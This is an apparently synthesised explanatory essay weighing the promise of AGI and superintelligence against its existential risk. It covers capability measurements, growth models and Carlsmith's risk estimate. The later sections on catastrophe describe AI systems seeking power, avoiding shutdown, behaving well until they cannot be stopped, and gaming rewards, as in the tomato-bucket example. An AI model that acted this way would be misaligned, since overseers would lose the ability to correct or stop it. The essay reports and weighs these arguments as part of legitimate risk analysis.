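# Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence as research goals: existential promise and risk weighed against near-term effects

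## What is meant by AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several leading AI companies want to build one, and some aim to go further and build superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Supporters expect very large gains in health, knowledge and wealth. Critics warn that it could end in human extinction or in people permanently losing control of their future. Others think talk of either outcome distracts from AI's current effects on work and society. Some of this disagreement is about facts that aren't yet known, but a fair amount comes from people using the same words for different things.

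### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine does not meet this definition, because it greatly outperforms humans only at chess. A system slightly better than people at everything would not meet it either, because its advantage would be too small, though it would surely be AGI.

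"AGI" has no settled definition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The two definitions are similar but may not be equivalent, because a task can be quite different from a piece of work.

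If AGI means a system that does at least as well as skilled people on most intellectual problems that an examiner can set and mark, one could defend calling GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, an AGI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown's claim covers only some domains, while the definition requires most problems, but the definition compares the system with skilled people rather than the very best.

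Now suppose AGI means a system that could hold down a skilled job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave Astra and five other models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capability. By this definition, the same model in the same month is not AGI.

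Both answers can be right because the model's abilities are so uneven. thezvi describes a system that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. OpenAI's launch figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), fit that description. Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts, and got the rest wrong at least once. "Most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans" is closer to the job definition, because the work includes finding out what the task is and getting it right every time.

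Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. The second part of this definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover, for instance under a dictatorship that nobody can remove or AI systems that nobody can control. Even a terrible event is not existential if humanity recovers from it. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, and humanity could recover from either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the prospect of such an early overthrow as an outlier view even among people who fear such events.

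Existential opportunity is the chance of a lasting and very large improvement in humanity's prospects. Ending most disease might qualify, but curing one disease would not. Protection from other existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic, also counts, so an advanced AI system can be both a new danger and a defence against older ones.

Near-term effects are what existing AI systems and their direct successors do to jobs, incomes, rights, information and the environment. The term classifies effects by the kind of system that causes them, and only loosely by date. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in the same weeks as Christiano that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, seems likely to come in 2027. If he is right, near-term effects and the effects of more advanced systems will arrive at about the same time.

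### From speculation to stated goal

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023.

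In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered what goals such a machine would pursue and whether its makers could control it. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, said that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". This distinction is still central to the dispute.

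Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts then signed an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, made public on 12 January 2015. The signatories thought the eradication of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and they asked for research on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding its "potential pitfalls". The accompanying research agenda covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, lost jobs and the possible loss of control over a superintelligence. Tegmark, who circulated the letter, wanted common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a serious existential risk and people who, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought one-sided talk of risks was maligning the field. People from both camps signed the letter.

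On 30 May 2023, hundreds of experts and executives signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention benefits or specific present harms, and critics soon objected that scientists should work on the known risks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were competing to build the most capable systems.

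Several AI companies have made AGI or superintelligence an official goal. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which its charter takes to include trying to build AGI itself. Anthropic describes its purpose less directly, as helping the world make a safe transition through transformative AI. In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within ten years. One of the two, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build only safe superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that the company's reporting on AI-driven research "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI", meaning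 recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors.

### How far systems had come by late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced with colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They timed experts on a set of software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculated the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, this was around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days using an older set of tasks, so the result depends partly on the choice of tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, traces METR's series at a stricter 80% success rate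 from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its collection has enough tasks that the model fails, and such tasks are running out. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a doubling time that includes the easier range will overstate how fast ability rose there.

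*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary, METR's new suite has more open-ended and far longer tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgment lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

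The ability that matters most for superintelligence is AI research itself. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing such research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgment soon became outdated. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Rates vary widely around that average, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam finds that requiring 80% success shortens the tasks agents can do to about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, even after an adjustment in the models' favour, and to about nine minutes in similar data from Google. Both descriptions can be accurate. A researcher who checks the output can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a research process that nobody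 supervises needs a success rate closer to 80%.

There is less evidence from outside evaluators. The Indian Express reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, with human researchers still in control. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that spending and other inputs account for much of the speed-up. AI does seem to be making AI research faster, but it is hard for anyone outside the company to check by how much.

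### What a comparison needs

Whether to build superintelligence, and how soon, turns on a handful of quantities:

- B, the size of the benefit if things go well, and L, the size of the loss if they end in catastrophe. Both use the world without superintelligence as the baseline.
- p, the probability of catastrophe if developers launch the system. Write p₀ for a launch now and pₜ for a launch after t years of further work on safety.
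- N, the near-term gains and losses from more ordinary AI.
- C, what the delay costs, for instance in the lives of people who die while waiting for cures.

In the simplest version, a launch now has an expected value of (1 − p₀)B − p₀L, and a launch after a delay has (1 − pₜ)B − pₜL − C. Subtracting one from the other, waiting is better when

(p₀ − pₜ)(B + L) > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that one more year of work would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the value lost to the delay is less than a hundredth of B + L, the difference in value between the best outcome and the worst.

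This condition includes only the reduction in risk, not its level. Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 20% and still disagree about a pause, because one thinks that time would lower the risk and the other doubts it. The level matters when deciding whether to launch at all. Launching is better than never launching when p is below B/(B + L). This is a simple example of a risk cut-off, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still the better choice in a model. Someone who thinks that the risk is very high and that waiting would never lower it has no reason in this arithmetic to delay, though perhaps a strong reason never to launch.

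How N enters depends on what a delay stops. If it stops only superintelligence, ordinary AI carries on with or without the delay, so its effects cancel out of the timing question. If it stops AI development in general, the near-term gains that people forgo become part of C, and any near-term harms they avoid reduce it. B and L depend heavily on whether we count only the interests of people alive now or also those of everyone who might live later.

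The difference p₀ − pₜ may be the hardest of these quantities to estimate. OpenAI reports that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, grew by 77% from January to September 2026. This measures effort, and would be hard to convert into an estimate of how much safer a year's wait would make the launch.

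## How AGI could bring very large benefits

The benefit B in the comparison above depends on AI systems doing research, research as a whole speeding up as a result, and people turning the new knowledge into medicines, cheaper goods and defences against dangers such as pandemics. Any of these steps could work less well than supporters hope, or take longer, and a cure that arrives decades late would not help people who have already died of the disease.

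### From research to medicine, wealth and protection

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's reasons for wanting AGI. They expect it to raise living standards across the world, speed up scientific discovery and lower barriers to innovation by letting individuals and small organisations tackle problems that now require a large institution. To support the case for more research, they cite an estimate that each dollar spent on research brings society at least $4 in benefits, and plausibly more than $20. This estimate is an average over the research people choose to fund today. If AI multiplied the amount of research many times over, the extra projects might well be worth less than the ones people picked first.

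Some of the other figures measure the possible gain, not how much of it AI would deliver. For example, world output in 2100 would be 56% higher if every child reached basic skills. AI tutors might help, and in one large experiment practice with GPT-4 improved results on maths problems, but that is far short of giving every child basic skills. The example from science is closer to a finished result. A deep-learning system found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials, though someone still has to make each material and find a use for it.

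In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that designs experiments and has people or robots carry them out. He predicts that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

He attributes more than half of all progress in biology to a few discoveries, perhaps one a year. These are often new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so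 many teams could work at once. He limits his estimate to ten times because some discoveries need earlier ones, and because experiments take time however clever their designer is.

The evidence can be explained in other ways. A researcher who has made one discovery finds it easier to get money and good students, which would help with the next one even if the first was luck. There were a great many oddities of bacteria to study in the 1980s, and it is easier in hindsight to see which one deserved attention. More and better researchers would surely help, but the factor of ten is a guess, as Amodei himself says.

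He expects clinical trials to cause less delay than most people think. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting their effect takes a huge study. A drug that works very well needs a smaller study, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. The argument is good when applied to infections but weaker for ageing, where the outcome takes decades to appear, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts it.

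The same progress would bring protection from pandemics, since faster biology means faster vaccines, but not from war. Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that a coalition of democracies will get ahead and use its lead well, which depends more on politics than on research. He is also less confident about poverty than about disease, because corruption and weak institutions stand in the way. Of the benefits that might count as existential opportunity, defence against disease has by far the best support.

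The AI systems Amodei describes are better than leading human experts, but he doesn't assume they will become far better still. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, LessWrong's discussion of the essay, objected that he gives no argument for progress stopping there. Amodei does address this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, most of the benefits come from AGI, and superintelligence adds comparatively little. Progress could become much faster than even Amodei expects if the returns don't diminish in this way.

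### When research feeds on itself

A standard model in economics describes the growth of ideas with the equation

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already found the easy ones.

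While people do all the research, R grows only as fast as the number of researchers, at a rate n. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, A^(φ−1) shrinks as A rises, and growth settles at λn/(1 − φ), the rate at which the increase in R exactly offsets this. With λ = 0.75, φ = −0.25 and 4% more researchers each year, ideas grow by 2.4% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls towards zero.

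AI could remove this limit. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(λ+φ)

where c is a constant. What happens next depends on whether λ + φ is above or below 1. Suppose that A starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year, so that c = 0.1, and keep λ at 0.75. With φ = −0.25 the exponent is 0.5, and with φ = 0.75 it is 1.5.

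| | λ + φ = 0.5 | λ + φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of A | 8.3 years | 5.9 years |
| Second doubling | 11.7 years | 4.1 years |
| Third doubling | 16.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Fourth doubling | 23.4 years | 2.1 years |

On the left, A equals (1 + 0.05t)² after t years. It never stops rising, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. On the right, A equals 1/(1 − 0.05t)², which is 4 after ten years, 400 after nineteen and infinite after twenty. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then. While it holds, progress keeps getting faster even though nobody adds people or chips. This is a mathematical form of the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted. When λ + φ is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a steady rate.

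Shah and colleagues discuss estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024) that give little evidence either way on whether AI research meets this condition. If φ is below 1, the condition holds when the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the critical value of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

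The equation also treats thinking as the only source of progress. AI researchers need to run experiments on scarce computers too, so this simplification makes an explosion look too easy. Holding the number of chips fixed, as the equation does, has the opposite effect, because companies keep buying more.

### What would slow the chain

Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks done one after another, and an AI system learns to do nine of them 100 times as fast. The tenth task still takes an hour, so the whole job goes from 600 minutes to about 65, and output rises about ninefold. Even if the AI did its nine tasks instantly, output would rise only tenfold.

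Automating most tasks speeds up work less when the remaining task is a long one. In an invented example, nine of the ten steps in developing a drug take four months each and the last, a clinical trial, takes 64 months. If AI did the nine steps instantly, development would still take 64 months instead of 100, so the same team would finish only about 1.6 times as many drugs in the same time. The percentage of tasks automated, here 90%, can therefore be a very misleading measure of progress.

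Economists call a slow task that limits overall output a weak link. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up economic growth, which has been about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. But he argues that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

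Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, put weak links into a model of the whole economy. According to a summary by Markus' Academy (2026), they attribute around half of past growth to automation and then use the model to speculate about AI. The forecasts vary a lot with the assumptions. Coey (2026), who criticises the model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, takes from it a forecast that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. In the model's fastest scenario, the growth rate reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, considers even that too low and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen earlier.

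Whether bottlenecks prevent explosive growth may depend mainly on the speed of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the ten-task example, no task would hold up the job for long if AI took over each one soon after it became the slowest.

Some physical work may resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour can remain necessary even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. The paper assumes that such a task exists, and good enough robots would make that assumption false. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the cost of having people verify what AI produces as the main bottleneck. Better robots would not reduce that cost, and verification may become harder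 as AI's work goes further beyond what the people checking it understand.

Experiments, energy and materials also limit AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the company had a million AI researchers but the same computers, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. Adding computers takes electricity, money and sites. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

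Amodei accepts most of this but replies that intelligence "routes around" obstacles over time. Researchers might, for instance, learn from cells in a dish what now takes an animal experiment, or improve the system of clinical trials. This is plausible, and it makes the question when the benefits will arrive rather than whether they will, though the timing matters almost as much to people who are ill now.

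### The evidence of 2026

Mathematics has fewer of these obstacles than other sciences. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the unformalised results. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but mathematicians still have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted and whether it matters. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics has advanced, though they probably represent some progress.

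An example from biology is more doubtful. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have contributed, but the example would not show that AI can replace years of laboratory work.

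Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The rise is large, but outsiders have reason to be cautious about the level, because people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole much faster, for the same reason as in the ten-task example. Anthropic has not reported a sustained twofold speed-up. METR, an outside group, estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, though the true figure could well be higher.

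Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress already feeds on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and multiplied three quantities:

- The return to research effort. They set this at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year.
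- The effect of efficiency on ability. They put this at about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- The effect of ability on research, meaning how much one more index point raises research productivity. This is the hardest to measure.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. This requires the third quantity, the gain in research productivity for each index point, to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

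To estimate how close AI is to this, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and the staff's estimate is very likely too high, according to the paper. A twofold gain, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, would be only about 4% per point.

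But the threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, including one of tenfold a year rather than the threefold it uses. If the tenfold estimate is used and the rest of the formula stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would be enough to pass it. The gain per point has probably also risen lately, as the paper stresses, and an average over 16 points would hide this. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a modest change in the inputs would reverse it.

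*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. The number is above 1 when each generation of AI amplifies the improvements of the last. The speed of progress alone would not show whether this is happening. In this model, the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more.

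The size of the benefits depends heavily on which abilities accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Models already tend to beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. AI that is very good at optimising algorithms could quickly improve AI research but speed up medicine only a little, because medical data is messy and trials are slow.

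In that case, the dangers of fast-improving AI could arrive well before the cures. Jones argues that weak links, which slow the benefits, may also bring the risks forward, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link in a chain.

### Whether superintelligence would solve climate change

Supporters often say that superintelligence would solve problems such as climate change and poverty. The 2025 philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects to this claim, and particularly to the proposal to build AI faster now, despite its energy use, and let the resulting superintelligence repair the climate.

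The paper distinguishes between a superintelligence that could solve any solvable problem and a more limited one. Nobody knows how to build the unlimited kind, and its calculations might take too long for the answer to be useful. A limited system would be more feasible, but it might lack the abilities needed to solve the problem. The paper argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that an AI fluent in language may lack social skill or scientific creativity.

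The more important argument is that climate change and poverty persist partly because many parties act in their own short-term interest. Solving these problems means persuading those parties to act differently, and a cleverer plan doesn't change their interests. The plan would also have to work in time, at a bearable cost, and be morally acceptable to all, and there may be no such plan.

The point about coordination is strong, but requiring a solution that everyone finds acceptable sets a standard that hardly any policy or technology has ever met. The paper also concludes that failure is much more likely than success because there is no good evidence for success. Missing evidence is a reason for doubt, but it isn't enough to estimate the odds. The paper's examples of what AI cannot do come mostly from work published by 2024, so they are out of date, even if the general warning still applies.

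The best reply is that technology can make some of the coordination unnecessary. If AI helped to invent clean power that cost less than coal, even with storage included, a company that cared only about profit would choose it. This is how Amodei's idea of routing around obstacles would apply to the climate, and it explains how better research could help even if human motives don't change. The paper allows that a fairly cheap and easy solution might turn up, so the two sides disagree about how likely that is and how soon it would come.

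The reply works better for some parts of the problem than for others. New power stations take years to build, and owners of old ones have a reason to keep running them. Better machines would make it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but each country would still prefer that another paid, because everyone would benefit whoever did.

It also gives little support to the plan of accepting more emissions now in the hope that superintelligence will clean them up. That plan would work only if AI found a solution and people built it on a large scale soon enough to make up for the extra damage. Someone could reasonably expect AI to help a great deal with the climate and still think the plan unwise, because it accepts definite emissions in return for an uncertain solution.

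## How AGI could lead to existential catastrophe

AI could cause an existential catastrophe in two main ways. An AI system could pursue goals that nobody intended and take power from people, or people could use AI to do enormous harm on purpose. Researchers have written far more about the first, and most of the dispute over p, the probability of catastrophe, is about the first too.

### The argument from misalignment

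The argument that a misaligned AI system, one with unintended goals, could cause a catastrophe has six premises:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that make plans to achieve goals.
2. A system can be very intelligent without having good goals.
3. Training may give some of these systems goals that nobody intended.
4. With almost any goal, such a system would do better if it gained power and avoided shutdown.
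5. People might fail to correct it in time.
6. The loss of control could be permanent.

Bostrom set out the claim about intelligence and the claim about power in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, his orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system built to lose at chess. Making it smarter would make it better at losing but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win. Carlsmith adds that the thesis concerns only what is possible. It implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but the two might still tend to go together in practice, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

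The way developers train AI gives reason to expect it to have bad goals. They reward behaviour they can measure, which may differ from what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. A goal that works in the training environment can also fail elsewhere. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful.

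Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this problem at the centre of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose exactly which goals the systems end up with. They compare training with evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, yet humans now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

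Bostrom's claim about power is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A system that aims to cure cancer and one that aims to win at chess would both do better with more computers, more money and no interruptions. Each would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then reach its goal, even if it hated no one and did not value survival for its own sake.

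The loss might be permanent because a capable misaligned system would work against the people trying to stop it, and it might behave well until they no longer could. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith used a version of this argument to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2070. His premises concern systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true.

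| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
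| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith originally put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Because he multiplied the probabilities of successive stages, his figures also show how likely the earlier stages are. His original numbers gave a 14% chance of power-seeking AI doing a trillion dollars of damage, so in most of those cases people would still avoid permanent disempowerment.

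The claims in the first two rows now look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Someone who thinks progress since then has confirmed both can set them to 100%, which raises the product to about 10% even if their view of alignment hasn't changed.

Small differences in each row can change the product a lot. If all six probabilities are 90%, the product is 53%. At 50% it is 1.6%, and at 20% it is 0.006%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates give a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

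The number of premises can also affect the estimate, because people are often reluctant to say that anything is more than 80% likely. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, but if someone splits every premise in two and assigns 80% to each half, the product falls to 7%. Splitting a premise shouldn't change the answer, so each half should get about 89%, but this is easy to forget. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises and again got about 5%. He had already settled on his views by then, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that the number of premises had no effect.

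Treating the premises as independent can cause an even larger error. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise is then 18% likely on its own, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.003%. But if one premise is true, alignment is more likely to be hard, which makes the next premise more likely. The correct figure for each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, is 18% for the first, 50% for the second, 82% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest. Their product is 5.3%, more than a thousand times as large.

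Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But it is hard to fully imagine a world where they are, and he admits that he may have underestimated how connected the premises are. One premise being true can also make a later one less likely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage would frighten people into acting, which could reduce the chance of complete disempowerment.

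In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low", partly because the argument treats catastrophe as a series of things that must all go wrong, when it may be more natural to think of many separate ways it could happen. If catastrophe requires six failures, each 80% likely, its probability is 26%, but if safety requires six successes, each 80% likely, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen without all his premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for this.

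The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling how large the risk is. Someone who puts the total at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% can compare their estimates row by row to see which row accounts for most of the difference.

### How much power AI systems would seek

The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that AI systems would try to preserve themselves. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because they evolved under competition, and that AI, which did not evolve this way, will lack these drives unless someone builds them in.

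This is a good reason not to assume that an AI system would fear death or enjoy power, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its objectives, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. LeCun's view is more plausible for systems with short-term goals, because a system whose only goal is to finish its current task has little to gain from surviving afterwards.

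Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals, but he questions whether AI systems would seek nearly enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He writes that he would find money very useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few would do serious harm to get them, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe works only if a wide range of AI agents are likely to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly just shown that power would be useful.

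Showing that AI systems will be misaligned is not enough either. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Thorstad thinks the known examples of bad goals fall far short of the required degree of misalignment, and many of them involve very simple systems. Language models interpret instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could give the right answer when asked, but this is weak evidence of how a system would act during a long task when nobody was asking about ethics.

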